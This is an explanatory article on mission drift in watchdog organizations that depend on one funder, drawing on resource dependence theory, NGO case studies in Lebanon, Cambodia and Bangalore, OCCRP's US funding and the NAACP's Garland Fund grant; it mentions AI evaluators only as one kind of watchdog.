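# Mission drift in watchdog organizations that depend on a single funder

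## How dependence on one funder can change a watchdog

A watchdog is an organization whose stated purpose is to examine the conduct of others and report on it, including critically. Examples include auditors, election monitors, consumer groups, investigative newspapers and, more recently, organizations that test artificial intelligence systems for dangerous behavior. The public benefits most from this work but rarely pays for it directly. The money comes instead from foundations, governments, wealthy donors or, in some trades, the companies being examined. When one source supplies most of the income, the watchdog's findings can affect its own survival.

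Mission drift is a lasting change in an organization's work or statements, away from its stated purpose, that is not explained by its own judgment of what serves that purpose. A watchdog that drops a subject because its staff have concluded it was never very important has changed its strategy rather than drifted. Funder dependence is the extent to which losing one funder would prevent an organization from continuing its work. A dependent organization does not necessarily drift, since it may live off one patron for decades and still say whatever it likes.

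Suppose a small-town newspaper's biggest advertiser is a car dealer, and a reporter hears that the dealer has been selling cars with bad brakes. The dealer has never called the editor, but the editor knows the dealer's ads cover the payroll. The editor decides that the story needs another source, and then that the reporter is needed at the town council. Either decision would be defensible on its own. But if the paper goes five years without criticizing the dealer, while reporting freely on every other business in town, it has drifted without anyone ordering it to.

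*Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, a study of US newspapers and car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014, found that papers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised more regularly with them over the previous two years. Recalls make a good test because newspapers rely on both readers, who want to hear about the danger, and manufacturers, who would rather they didn't.

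### Resource dependence theory

Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, gave the general account of such pressure that much later research builds on. Their resource dependence theory explains what an organization does less by the wishes of its leaders than by who controls the things it needs. The core idea came from the sociologist Richard Emerson, and Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, put it compactly: one party has power over another when it controls something that the other values and cannot get elsewhere. In Emerson's 1962 version, dependence rises in proportion to how much a goal matters to the dependent party, and falls as that party finds it easier to reach the goal some other way. Applied to a watchdog, that gives roughly:

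funder's power ∝ importance of the money ÷ availability of other money

Nobody can quantify either term, but the ratio is still useful. It helps explain why a foundation that gives a million dollars a year has little hold over a group that three other foundations would gladly support, and a great deal over one in a field with no other donors.

A resource can also be important even if it makes up a tiny part of the budget. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, a review of the evidence, stresses Pfeffer and Salancik's notion of criticality, which is whether the organization could keep functioning without the resource. A pollution inspector pays nothing for permission to enter a factory but can't inspect it without that permission. Access dependence is reliance on the examined party for entry, data, computing power or permission to publish, whether or not money changes hands. It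 matters a good deal for an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with agreed access to its systems and records. Such an assessor might take no fee and still need the company's consent to see anything.

AcaWiki's summary of *The external control of organizations* lists discretion over how a resource is allocated among the determinants of dependence, along with the resource's importance and the concentration of control over it. The role of discretion explains the appeal of a levy, a compulsory charge on an industry to pay for its oversight. The money is just as important under a levy, but no individual company can choose to withhold it.

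Nienhüser judged the theory well confirmed on the whole. An early study by Pfeffer, for example, found that the larger the share of sales that Israeli companies made to the state, the more willing their managers were to go along with hypothetical government demands. Davis and Cobb were less convinced. They pointed out that the original work on mergers and shared board members compared whole industries, and that a pattern across industries need not hold for single firms. Nienhüser's own criticism is more serious for predicting what a watchdog will do. The theory describes several responses to pressure (complying, creating the illusion of compliance, finding other sources, trying to gain some control over the controller) but doesn't systematically explain when an organization will choose each one. It can therefore be used to predict where a watchdog will face pressure, but not whether the watchdog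 will give way.

### Five routes of influence

A funder can influence a field before any grantee changes its mind. Funders choose organizations that already agree with them, so agreement between a funder and its grantee does not by itself show influence. This selection effect can still change what the public hears. If ten groups hold ten different views of a pesticide and a donor pays for the three mildest, those three will publish more and hire more people, and the other seven may fold. The field as a whole then leans toward milder views, even though each group has stayed faithful to its mission.

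Explicit conditions are the crudest way for a funder to influence a watchdog and the easiest to prove, because they tend to be documented. Examples include a clause giving the funder a say over publication, a grant restricted to one topic, or a letter asking for a project to stop. They are also less powerful than one might expect. In *Change Can Be Good*, a draft paper reporting a pilot study, Tremblay-Boire consulted 52 randomly selected Canadian charities. Fifteen said that at least one funder had tried to impose a new activity or alter an existing one, and only three of the fifteen had complied. Some of the others negotiated and some refused. Three is probably a low count, since charities have an obvious reason to remember themselves as having resisted. Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson (2014), in *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions*, cite a 1998 survey that found a higher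 rate, with nearly a quarter of respondents admitting that they had changed priorities or goals to get a particular contribution. Responsible Statecraft (2023) reported that outright censorship at nuclear policy think tanks was rare but could be drastic. Giving in can also lead to further demands because, as Nienhüser explains, a funder who has succeeded once expects the next demand to succeed too.

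Anticipatory adjustment means changing plans or softening findings because of what a funder might think, without being asked, as the newspaper editor did. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) retells a case that shows how this might look from outside. The Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to the American pediatric dentists' association, officially with no conditions. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift its statements began describing the evidence as "unclear." The dentists may have reread the literature, or someone may have been thinking about next year's grant. An outsider can't tell which from the statements alone. This is a general difficulty with anticipatory adjustment, which may be the most common of the five routes and leaves the least evidence.

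Funding also changes an organization through its hiring and its metrics. Pfeffer and Salancik thought that outside control worked largely through the choice of executives, since those who control critical resources tend to use their power to influence who gets the top jobs. Departments also gain standing when they solve the organization's most pressing problem, and in a watchdog with one large grant, that department may well be the team that works on the grant. Metrics have a similar effect. Tremblay-Boire describes a funder that rated its grantees on how much affordable housing they developed, although one grantee believed that minor home repairs would do more for its neighborhood. The grantee took the risk of objecting, but a less confident one would have started building. For a watchdog, the equivalent might be a funder that counts meetings with officials, which favors polite work over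 work that might make officials refuse to meet. After ten years of this, the senior staff may sincerely prefer the funded program, because the people who preferred something else have left. Drift is then hard to distinguish from the organization's own judgment, and the change can outlast the funder.

A funder can also leave for reasons unrelated to the watchdog, such as a new foundation president, a bad year in the stock market, or a sense that the problem is solved. The watchdog then shrinks, closes, or takes money from whoever is still offering, on their terms. The harm depends on how much notice the watchdog gets, how large its reserves are, and above all whether it can find other funders. When a funder that dominates a whole field leaves, few alternatives remain because all its former grantees start looking for money at the same time. Long before any funder leaves, the possibility can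 make it seem prudent for a watchdog to adjust its work to what it expects the funder to want.

### Three kinds of funder

The most direct conflict of interest arises when the watched party pays the watchdog. In this arrangement, known as auditee-pays, the party being examined also chooses its examiner. Company audits usually work this way, as do most credit ratings, and fact-checkers working for Meta and pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat have also been paid by the parties whose content or emissions they checked. Every unfavorable finding hurts the payer, who can hire a more lenient examiner next time. This gives the examiner a reason to soften its findings under every contract. But everyone can see the conflict, so readers can give the findings less weight and regulators can write rules about it.

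A funder has an indirect stake when it has a financial interest in the party its grantee examines. For example, a foundation might hold most of its endowment in shares of one oil company and also fund a group that monitors oil spills. Even if the foundation never gives the group an order, a damaging report about that company would shrink the endowment that funds the next grant, while one about a competitor would do no harm and might even help. If this influences the group, its reports would probably be unusually mild about that company but not about others. Few readers would think to check for this, because the money comes from a charity with a reassuring name. The same concern applies to some of the philanthropy that funds AI evaluators.

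Bertrand and colleagues studied a similar arrangement in the United States, where federal agencies must publish proposed rules and take public comments on them. Corporations commented, and so did nonprofits that had received grants from those corporations' foundations. The grants were legal, tax-exempt and hard to trace. An official who read both comments would reasonably take them for independent opinions and give them more weight than a comment from the company alone. The harm depends on the official not knowing about the grant, so disclosure is a more natural remedy here than for an examiner whose client is already publicly known.

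Some funders have an agenda but no financial stake in what the watchdog finds. They care about a cause but see it a little differently from the grantee. Tremblay-Boire gives the example of a foundation that urges a successful food bank to start career counseling, reasoning that unemployment sends people to food banks. Nobody is hiding anything and the counseling may do a lot of good, but staff spend less time on food. Funders like this are fairly unlikely to change a watchdog's findings, but they can change which subjects it investigates. Development NGOs have faced this pressure for decades, and the Garland Fund's support for the NAACP raises the same question in the civil rights movement. The findings are less safe in two cases, because a watchdog will find it awkward to criticize the funder itself and almost as awkward to publish evidence that the funder's favorite remedy doesn't work.

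### Measuring concentration

Funding concentration is how unevenly an organization's income is spread over its sources. The usual measure is the Herfindahl index, which economists devised for trade and industry and researchers have applied to nonprofits since 1991. The index is the sum of the squares of each source's share of income, with shares written as fractions. An organization with a single funder scores 1, and one with ten equal funders scores 0.10.

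Suppose a watchdog has four funders who supply 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of its income:

0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same figure, here about 3.3. Now suppose that the two largest funders are separate foundations whose wealth comes from the same company. Counting them as one source of 70 percent gives a different answer:

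0.70² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54

A figure of 0.54 corresponds to fewer than two equal funders, although the money in the accounts hasn't changed. Which figure is right depends on the risk in question. If a foundation's board might lose interest, 0.30 is the better number, because the two boards decide separately. The 0.54 figure is better for the risk that a scandal at the company, perhaps one the watchdog itself uncovers, would hit most of the budget at once.

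Chikoto, Ling and Neely (2016), in *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman-Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research*, show how much an organization's concentration score depends on how its income sources are grouped. In their example, one organization receives $1, $49 and $50 from three sources, and another receives $25, $25 and $50. Both score 0.50 if the first two sources are combined, but they score 0.49 and 0.375 if all three are counted separately. Using data on 103,701 American nonprofits, they also found that coarser groupings often hid relationships between concentration and financial health. Most of this research is less useful for studying watchdogs because it counts types of income (donations, fees, investments) and not individual funders. A charity funded by one billionaire and a charity funded by fifty thousand small donors can both score 1, since all their money is donations.

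The index also leaves out half of Emerson's ratio, because it measures each funder's share of the watchdog's funding but not how easily the watchdog could replace that funder. Two organizations can both score 0.30 even if one could replace its largest funder within months and the other never could. The index doesn't measure access dependence either.

### What concentration offers in return

Watchdogs often accept a dominant funder because nobody else offered, but the arrangement also has real advantages. One funder can approve a grant in a week, while a coalition of twelve needs a year of meetings. One large grant can pay for a laboratory or a team of specialists that no collection of small grants would cover. A funder who commits for ten years lets a watchdog start an investigation that will take six, and removes some of the threat that the funder will leave.

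Research on growth partly supports this. According to Chikoto and colleagues, earlier studies link diverse income to financial stability and concentrated income to growth in capacity. *Benefits and Drivers of Nonprofit Revenue Concentration* (von Schnurbein and Fritz, 2017) found that among more than 200 Swiss fundraising charities, those with more concentrated revenue grew more between 2005 and 2012. These findings concern growth rather than candor, and charities in general rather than watchdogs.

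Having many funders can cause what Tremblay-Boire calls administrative drift, in which fundraising and paperwork crowd out the programs. Each funder wants a proposal, a budget in its preferred format and a report. Fifteen of the charities in the pilot study were collecting separate information just for funders. A small watchdog with nine grants is independent of any one donor, but if its director spends most of the week writing applications, it may do little monitoring.

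### Telling drift from selection and honest change

Suspicious patterns are easy to find, but demonstrating mission drift requires a record of what the watchdog did before and after its funding changed, a comparison with similar organizations whose funding did not change, and a way to rule out innocent explanations.

Credit rating agencies, which grade the chance that a borrower will fail to repay its bonds, are an unusually clean example. Investors used to pay for the grades. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in July 1974, so for four years the two agencies graded the same bonds but were paid by different people. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared their grades for corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. Before Standard & Poor's switched, Moody's gave the same bonds higher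 grades. Afterwards the gap disappeared because Standard & Poor's grades rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. A general improvement in the bond market cannot explain the rise, since Moody's was grading the same bonds. The rise also appeared only where the conflict of interest was greatest, among bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade.

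Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same change of payer and reached a different conclusion. After the switch, the agencies that charged issuers predicted default more accurately and promptly relative to those that charged investors, and their more optimistic ratings were associated with higher profits later. Bonsall's explanation is that companies share private information with the agencies they hire. Both studies found that ratings rose, but they disagree about whether the rise was deserved, and a before-and-after comparison cannot settle that without a separate measure of accuracy. Defaults provide such a measure for bond ratings, but most watchdogs publish judgments that cannot be checked so clearly against later events.

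To account for selection effects, Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair of company and nonprofit with itself over time, so a lasting affinity between the two could not explain the results. Using US rulemaking records from 2003 to 2016, they found that a nonprofit was 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company had donated to it in the preceding year. The wording of the two comments was also most similar in the year just after a donation, even relative to the pair's usual similarity. This is strong evidence that the timing of donations matters, but the study offers two possible explanations. Nonprofits may be selling their comments, or companies may be very good at identifying when a nonprofit agrees with them and needs help with costs. The second explanation requires corporate foundations to time their grants very precisely, so the first seems likelier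 for at least some grants.

The remaining innocent explanation is that the organization itself chose to change. *Taking Nonprofits at Their Word* (Berlan, 2013) followed 152 internationally active nonprofits over 14 years and examined four of them closely. It found little support for the idea that outside pressure drives change. The case studies pointed to internal politics, in which groups of staff and leaders competed to have their interpretation of the mission adopted. One nonprofit moved from scattered one-time projects to long-term work in particular communities within a year of creating a new post to head its programs. Its mission statement did not change, so someone who looked only at its projects might have concluded that it had drifted from its mission under pressure from a donor, while the statement alone would have shown no change at all.

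Organizations also copy each other. Koch and colleagues tracked nonprofits in Minneapolis and St. Paul over nine years and found that the mission statements of organizations a nonprofit had ties with helped predict later changes in its own. A watchdog that changes along with its whole field may therefore be copying its peers rather than yielding to its funder, which is why the comparison group matters. But the comparison fails if the same funder pays for the whole field, because every organization in it is then under the same pressure. This is common in small fields with one big donor. The remaining evidence is mostly plans that staff wrote before the grant arrived, minutes of the meeting where a project was dropped, letters between the director and the foundation, and interviews with people who have since left and no longer need the money.

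## Development NGOs and donors that change priorities

Aid donors revise their priorities every few years, and all their grantees then have to decide at about the same time whether to change their work to keep the funding. That makes foreign aid a good place to study mission drift. Nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) in poorer countries often depend on grants from a few foreign governments and have little local funding. Most aren't watchdogs in the strict sense. They plant trees, run clinics and campaign, and only some name polluters or document abuse. Research on them therefore provides much evidence about whether funders change what an organization works on, but very little about whether funders soften what it says.

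### Four responses in Lebanon

Abouassi (2012), in *Hands in the Pockets of Mercurial Donors*, traced the decisions of four Lebanese environmental NGOs over about 15 years. They were of similar size, and all took money from the same two foreign government aid agencies, Donor A and Donor B. Donor A paid for rural development in the early 1990s, then for welfare services, good governance and finally democracy. Donor B went from general development to human rights by a similar path. The NGOs are anonymous, but one did scientific research, one protected forests, one ran awareness campaigns and one started out with projects on solid waste. This is what each of them did with Donor A's money:

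| Donor A's priority | Research group | Forest group | Awareness group | Waste group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural development | Farming research | Reforestation | Irrigation | Tree planting, clean-ups |
| Welfare services | Did not apply | Income from recycled and local goods | Did not apply | Services for the elderly |
| Good governance | Did not apply | Environmental advocacy | Citizenship | Citizenship |
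| Democracy | Did not apply | Youth in environmental debates | Youth participation in elections | Voter education for youth |

Abouassi classified these decisions using a scheme from the economist Albert Hirschman, who described in 1970 how customers react when a product gets worse. They can leave (exit), complain (voice), or stay and hope it improves (loyalty). Abouassi used loyalty for NGOs that automatically do whatever the donor wants, and added a fourth response, adjustment, for those that deliberately change their activities to keep the grant.

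The research group, which had 100 members, two paid staff and eight donors, chose exit. When Donor A turned to welfare services, a former director favored considering an application because the group could offer services in heavily polluted areas. The members discussed the idea and decided against it. The director said it would have been "as if we would be wearing others' clothes and not our own." The group repeatedly declined Donor A's invitations to apply. Its exit from Donor B's funding was temporary. It skipped a round of social development money but returned for the next round, when it found room under "institutional development" for work on environmental regulations. The group was also the closest of the four to a watchdog. One founder described its role as talking about who is causing a problem as well as about the problem.

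The forest group, which had nine donors and some business income, used voice by taking counterproposals to Donor A. It turned welfare services into a program in which people earned money by making goods from recycled materials and local crops, and good governance into a campaign to get voters to press their representatives about the environment. The group probably wouldn't have designed these projects on its own, but they were all environmental. When Donor B moved to human rights, the group couldn't see how to fit that theme to environmental work and didn't apply.

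The awareness group eventually chose adjustment with Donor A. It first refused the welfare money because it said it was not a charity and services were the government's job. When the theme changed to good governance, it proposed a citizenship project, and later one on elections. A representative explained that "we saw other organizations taking money from the donor" and that the group decided to do the same. But it persuaded Donor B to pay for environmental lobbying and turned down Donor B's human rights money. Exit, voice and adjustment are better understood as descriptions of single decisions than as types of organization.

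Loyalty is the hardest response to attribute to any particular NGO. Abouassi's interviewees had many phrases for it, such as "donor worshipers," but apparently applied them only to other people's NGOs. The waste group came closest, since it took Donor A's money in every round and moved from trees to the elderly to elections. An expert who had been working with it resigned when it switched to citizenship. But its director's account, "We try to fit our ideas into the donor's clothes," sounds more like calculated adjustment than obedience. The director also denied that the mission had changed, and said that the group's understanding of it had developed. That may be sincere, but the understanding developed each time Donor A published a new theme.

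Mission statements would not have shown any of this, because many Lebanese NGOs write missions broad enough to cover almost anything. They do so because amending a mission requires the interior minister's written approval, and getting it can be slow and political.

The two groups that kept working on the environment had eight or nine donors and raised 21 and 17 percent of their 2008 budgets themselves. The other two had three or four donors and raised 6 and 9 percent, as resource dependence theory would predict. But the first pair also did regular strategic planning and changed leaders often, while the second pair did neither, and four cases are too few to separate the effects of funding from those of management.

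### A test on 49 organizations

AbouAssi and Tschirhart (2022), in *Testing the Strategic Response Model to Show Joint Effect of Resource Dependency*, tried the idea on a larger group. They surveyed environmental NGOs in Mount Lebanon, the country's largest region, after two Western aid agencies had shifted their funding away from the environment. Of the 53 NGOs that had taken money from either agency, 49 gave usable answers. Most had dealt with both agencies, so there were 91 responses.

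Their model considers both an NGO's dependence on the donor and its connections to the donor's other grantees. An NGO that barely needs the donor can leave, and one that needs it badly has to adapt, but a well-connected NGO may be able to negotiate. They measured connections by closeness centrality, which is high when an organization can reach all of the donor's other grantees in a few steps. They counted two grantees as linked if they were partners on a project the donor funded. They measured dependence in three ways: the share of its budget that the NGO raised itself, the donor's share of its outside funding, and the number of its outside funders, regardless of how much each gave. They split each measure into high and low.

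The researchers inferred each response from what the NGO did in the next funding round. If it submitted no proposal, they coded the response as exit (29). A proposal that fitted the donor's new theme but was still environmental counted as voice (24), and one with no environmental component counted as adjustment (38). They found no cases of loyalty.

| Dependence on donor | Connections | Predicted response | Share responding as predicted, across the three measures |
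|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | Exit | 80–93% |
| Low | Strong | Voice | 46–62% |
| High | Weak | Adjustment | 67–78% |
| High | Strong | Loyalty | 0% |

In the bottom row, NGOs that depended heavily on the donor and had strong connections chose voice in 40 to 61 percent of their responses, depending on the measure, although they should have been the most obedient. Voice was clearly their most common response on two of the three measures and tied with adjustment on the third. If this holds elsewhere, a dependent organization can partly protect itself through its relationships with the donor's other grantees, even if it can't find another donor.

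These numbers warrant caution because only 10 to 15 responses fall into the low-dependence, weak-connections group, and one of the three statistical tests reached only the 10 percent significance level. The researchers also never observed any bargaining. An NGO that quietly rewrote its tree-planting proposal to mention democracy would count as having used voice. Loyalty, by contrast, is likely to be undercounted, because it differs from adjustment in that the NGO never considered the alternatives, and few directors will report that on a survey.

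On two of the measures, more exits came from dependent NGOs with weak connections than from independent ones. This puzzled AbouAssi and Tschirhart, who suggested that NGOs used to outside money might be better at judging when a donor won't change its position. A simpler explanation is that there were far more dependent NGOs. On the measure of self-raised income, 11 of 40 responses in the dependent group were exits, compared with 8 of 10 in the independent group.

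In 38 of 91 cases, or 42 percent, an environmental organization responded to a change in donor priorities by proposing a project that wasn't environmental. This may be the most useful figure for estimating drift, and it is high for a single funding round. It isn't quite a rate of mission drift, because a proposal may fail and one project may not last.

### Cambodia and the price of earning money

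An NGO might try selling goods or services if a few donors have too much power over it. *Resource Dependence and Effects of Funding Diversification Strategies Among NGOs in Cambodia* (Khieng and Dahles, 2014) examines how this worked in Cambodia, where grants and donations supplied about 75 percent of NGO budgets. Khieng and Dahles surveyed 312 NGOs and interviewed leaders of 43.

The grant-funded NGOs gave accounts similar to the Lebanese ones. A group that promoted health through media broadcasting couldn't find enough funding for health work, so it wrote proposals on good governance, which its representative called "diversification" with a laugh. Other directors said they would turn down any grant that compromised the mission, and a few had tried to persuade donors with survey evidence.

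One organization that earned half its own budget credited this income with getting it through the economic crisis, and several leaders liked being able to spend earned income on salaries and administration, which grants often exclude. But a restaurant set up to train disadvantaged young people and reintegrate them into society focused so much on making money that in one year it reintegrated none of its trainees. Earlier research on nonprofits in rich countries had rated commercial income as only weakly likely to displace an organization's goals. Khieng and Dahles rated both commercial income and grants as moderately likely to do so, and government funding as the worst. A few NGOs seemed to exist only to win government contracts, and one director described sharing out about 40 percent of the budget after project costs. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments of the interviews, so the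 ranking is fairly uncertain.

Earned income would create a further problem for a watchdog. It can most easily sell its expertise, and the most likely buyers are often the organizations it examines.

### Two NGOs in Bangalore

*Funding does something to people* (Mount, 2021) describes a group that saw drift coming and tried to prevent it, which none of the studies above covers. It draws on 18 months of fieldwork between 2009 and 2016 and more than 75 interviews. Dosti (all names are pseudonyms) began in Bangalore in the late 1990s as an unfunded group that documented abuse of working-class sexual and gender minorities. From 2002, a ten-year grant from the Swedish government covered rent, salaries and conferences for a staff of 11.

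In late 2004 and early 2005, Dosti's board debated whether to take money for HIV/AIDS outreach. Everyone knew the danger, because HIV services had displaced the rights work of other groups. Dosti voted to accept about $300,000 on the understanding that it would treat health as a human rights issue. It opened seven drop-in centers and grew to about 170 staff. A board member, Johan, insisted that the activism and press conferences had continued, but a former staff member said the major human rights work had stopped. Either way, the balance between health and rights work had changed enormously, and volunteers gradually left. Mount went to one "community meeting" with about 80 chairs, and only some 20 people came, all of them employees.

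When staff complained in a letter to the board, Dosti threatened their jobs. Some of them left and founded Swastik, which would belong to its community and would not take HIV money. But there was little other funding in their field and the founders needed salaries, so they ended up taking HIV money. Three years after the founding, one of them said that "everyone thinks only of HIV." The funder also had a say in hiring. Utham, a founder with ten years' experience at Dosti, applied to be overall coordinator and was told that only the funder's representative had objected, because Utham didn't speak English.

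Dosti's case is more worrying for grant designers than Swastik's. Swastik had no real alternative, but Dosti already had long-term, flexible funding and could have refused the new grant. Accepting it made Dosti dependent, because the organization then had about 160 more salaries to keep paying. Generous core funding from one donor therefore may not prevent drift if a second donor offers much more money for related work.

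Mount's evidence comes mostly from critics. Dosti's remaining staff lost interest in talking once Mount began spending time with Swastik, and they might have described a group responding to a health crisis. Mount concludes only that two groups tried hard to keep their missions under such funding and failed, not that doing so is impossible.

### Charities that kept their mission

Henderson and Lambert (2017), in *Negotiating for survival*, studied four Scottish charities that supported people with disabilities and other additional needs, and judged that three of them had kept their missions. The fourth, "South," drifted even though it depended less on grants than "North," which kept its mission. Grants made up 68 percent of South's income and 82 percent of North's.

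North used information to protect itself. Its main funder, the Big Lottery Fund, which had once supplied 70 percent of its income, required it to start measuring its results but let it design the system. North built a database of the families it helped, identified those no grant covered, and made specific requests to other funders on their behalf. "East," which brought performing arts into hospitals, hired its performers as contractors so it could shrink when a grant ended. It also presented the same work as art, health or education depending on the funder. "West" lived mainly on investments from legacies. It refused government money because it lobbied the government for better services, and its chief executive preferred ten grants of £2,000 to one of £20,000 with conditions.

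South had set out to grow. Its fundraisers had income targets, and it expanded into places that funders favored. A bank wanted to support 1,000 children through South's schools program, and the chief executive admitted that the children would have had a better time if there had been only 600. South also began offering weekend services to children without disabilities, which went beyond its stated mission. Its ambition to grow seems to have contributed more to the drift than its dependence on funders did, although the two are hard to separate because a charity that uses grants to grow then needs more grants.

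A large study also gives some reason to doubt that outside money normally causes drift. In a University of Louisville dissertation, *Mission drift and the effectiveness of resource dependence theory*, Bullock (2022) analyzed 8,359 tax returns from 961 publicly supported US charities between 2010 and 2021. Bullock expected charities with commercial revenue or government funding to drift more, but found "no evidence" that either was associated with more drift. The management practices that resource dependence theory recommends also had no statistically significant effect.

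Bullock tested types of income rather than individual funders, so the null result doesn't show whether reliance on a single funder causes drift. Tax returns also seem unlikely to reveal a softened report or an abandoned investigation. Still, if government money routinely pulled charities away from their purposes, a sample this size should have shown some sign of it. The Lebanese, Cambodian and Indian studies all looked at places where a few foreign donors dominated and then changed their priorities, and that combination may be what causes drift.

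### The 2025 US aid cuts and an investigative newsroom

In January 2025 the new US administration froze most foreign aid. Over the following months it ended most US Agency for International Development (USAID) programs and closed the agency. A grantee whose donor stops paying altogether can't use voice, adjustment or loyalty, whereas the Lebanese grantees could still negotiate because their donors had only changed what they would pay for.

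One of the organizations affected was a watchdog, the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), an international network of investigative journalists that contributed to the Panama Papers, the 2016 leak about offshore companies. In December 2024, weeks before the freeze, the French news site Mediapart and several partners reported that OCCRP had started with money from a US law enforcement bureau and still got around half its budget from the US government. They also said that the government could veto the appointment of "key personnel," including OCCRP's head, Drew Sullivan. *The close relationship between OCCRP and the U.S. government* (2024), published by the Italian partner, Il Fatto Quotidiano, added that some grants were specifically for investigating US enemies.

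OCCRP called the veto claim false and said it hired and fired all its staff independently of donors, "without exception." Both sides may be describing the same contracts. A right to approve the people who run a grant is much weaker than a power to dismiss an editor, but it could still matter, because an organization that wants the grant has a reason not to nominate anyone it expects the government to reject.

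Grants for particular countries are a more plausible cause of drift, because they could change what OCCRP covers without changing the text of any story. The most serious charge would be that OCCRP was lenient toward Americans. Testing it would require comparing OCCRP's coverage of US officials and companies with that of similar newsrooms that took no US money, because funding agreements can't show whether the coverage was lenient.

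The dispute also raised a question about how OCCRP handles scrutiny of itself. The German public broadcaster NDR had started the investigation but then dropped its own report. In *German broadcaster NDR censored own investigation into world's largest consortium*, Philippin wrote for Mediapart that this happened after OCCRP put pressure on senior editors. Mediapart was not a neutral party by then, but if the account is right, OCCRP's conduct was at odds with its purpose of publishing what others want to hide.

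The US share of OCCRP's budget did harm whether or not it ever influenced a story, because it gave critics a way to dismiss the organization's work. This would have been harder if OCCRP had had twenty small funders. OCCRP had published an investigation of the Adani Group, an Indian conglomerate linked to Prime Minister Narendra Modi. According to IrpiMedia, an Italian outlet that defended OCCRP, a spokesperson for Modi's party cited Mediapart's report at a press conference on December 6, 2024, as proof of a US-funded attempt to destabilize India, and personal attacks on Indian reporters followed. OCCRP noted that in the United States, the commentator Michael Shellenberger told Congress that USAID "controlled" it.

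When the American money stopped, OCCRP laid off staff but kept publishing. Its survival suggests that it didn't depend entirely on that money. But an investigative newsroom can't fall back on volunteers, as the Lebanese research group did, and other newsrooms that had lost US grants were also looking for new donors. The cut made it possible to test the accusation that US grants steered OCCRP toward investigating US enemies. If they did, its choice of subjects should have changed after the grants ended, compared with newsrooms that never had them. The layoffs complicate the comparison, because a smaller staff would have had to drop some subjects anyway.

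## The NAACP and the Garland Fund

The donors in Lebanon announced their new themes openly, and anyone could see which NGOs followed. Scholars still disagree about whether something similar happened to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the best-known civil rights organization in the United States. Founded in 1909, the NAACP was largely a watchdog on racial violence in its early decades. Its staff investigated lynchings, sometimes at great personal risk, and published what they found. By the mid-1930s its main legal campaign concerned schools, and it led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against segregation in public schools. Between its early work on lynching and the schools campaign, the NAACP accepted the largest grant anyone had yet offered it, from the American Fund for Public Service, known as the Garland Fund.

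*The Price of Civil Rights* (Francis, 2019) argues that the Fund used its money to shift the NAACP's focus from racial violence to education, which it calls "movement capture." *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (Witt, 2022) gives a different account, which the 2025 book *The Radical Fund* presents at full length. Francis and Witt both used the two organizations' papers, and they disagree more about what the people involved wanted than about what happened.

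### A foundation that promised not to interfere

In 1920 a Harvard undergraduate named Charles Garland refused an inheritance of about $1 million because he objected to private property. Roger Baldwin, who had founded the American Civil Liberties Union that year, persuaded Garland to accept the money and give it to a board of activists to distribute. The fund grew to nearly $2 million in the stock market of the 1920s. Garland told the board not to use promises, conditions or anything else to control the policy of the groups it supported, and at first the board considered only proposals that came to it.

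The NAACP was then at the height of its campaign against lynching. A federal anti-lynching bill passed the House by a two-thirds vote but failed in the Senate. In 1923 the NAACP won *Moore v. Dempsey*, a case about 12 Black men whom an Arkansas court had condemned to death with a mob present. The Supreme Court ruled that a trial under mob domination was not fair. The NAACP then wanted a legal defense fund of $25,000 to $50,000, but its fund grew from $120.01 in 1923 to just $1,068 in 1924.

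The Garland Fund had already given $2,500 in October 1922 and $865.50 the following January for newspaper advertisements supporting the bill. According to Francis, no foundation had supported the NAACP before, and no donor had given it $1,000 or more, because the wealthy thought it too radical. Five foundations, including Rockefeller and Carnegie, supported the more moderate National Urban League. The source for this is a memo from January 1924, so it is weaker evidence about 1930. The NAACP relied mainly on its members' contributions and could have continued without the Fund, but it probably couldn't have paid for a national campaign of lawsuits.

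### How the plan narrowed

James Weldon Johnson, who ran the NAACP in the 1920s, was the only Black member of the Fund's original board. In 1924 he wrote a memo advising the Fund on how to help Black Americans, with lynching first and schools last. The table follows the plan from that memo to the campaign the NAACP finally ran, using the documents Francis cites.

| Date | Document | Money | What it covered |
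|---|---|---|---|
| April 1924 | Johnson's memo to the Fund | None specified | Publicity against lynching, legal defense, industrial workers, farmers, a fair share of school funds |
| October 1929 | Proposal by the Fund's Committee on Negro Work | $294,000–314,000 | Schools, voting, railroads, juries, with $10,000 for lynching |
| May 1930 | Plan the board approved | $100,000 | Schools, railroad cars, juries, housing |
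| 1933 | Revised plan | $20,000 requested, $10,000 approved | Schools, transportation |
| October 1934 | Memo by the NAACP's new chief lawyer | $10,000 | Schools |

The most important change came in May 1929. Morris Ernst, a lawyer and the Fund's treasurer, complained to the board that hardly any project excited its members. Ten days later the board stopped accepting applications and decided to fund only projects that its own members or committees sponsored. This effectively reversed Garland's original instruction. A committee of Ernst, Johnson and the journalist Lewis Gannett became responsible for civil rights.

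Their October 1929 proposal gave lynching the smallest sum in the budget, and the 19-page plan of May 1930 mentioned the NAACP's work on racial violence only twice, once as proof that the organization could win in court. Voting also disappeared between the two versions, although Francis pays less attention to that. The plan's omission of voting is telling because in March 1930 Walter White, the official who would soon succeed Johnson, listed cases that the NAACP was ready to bring, and the two he named both concerned voting.

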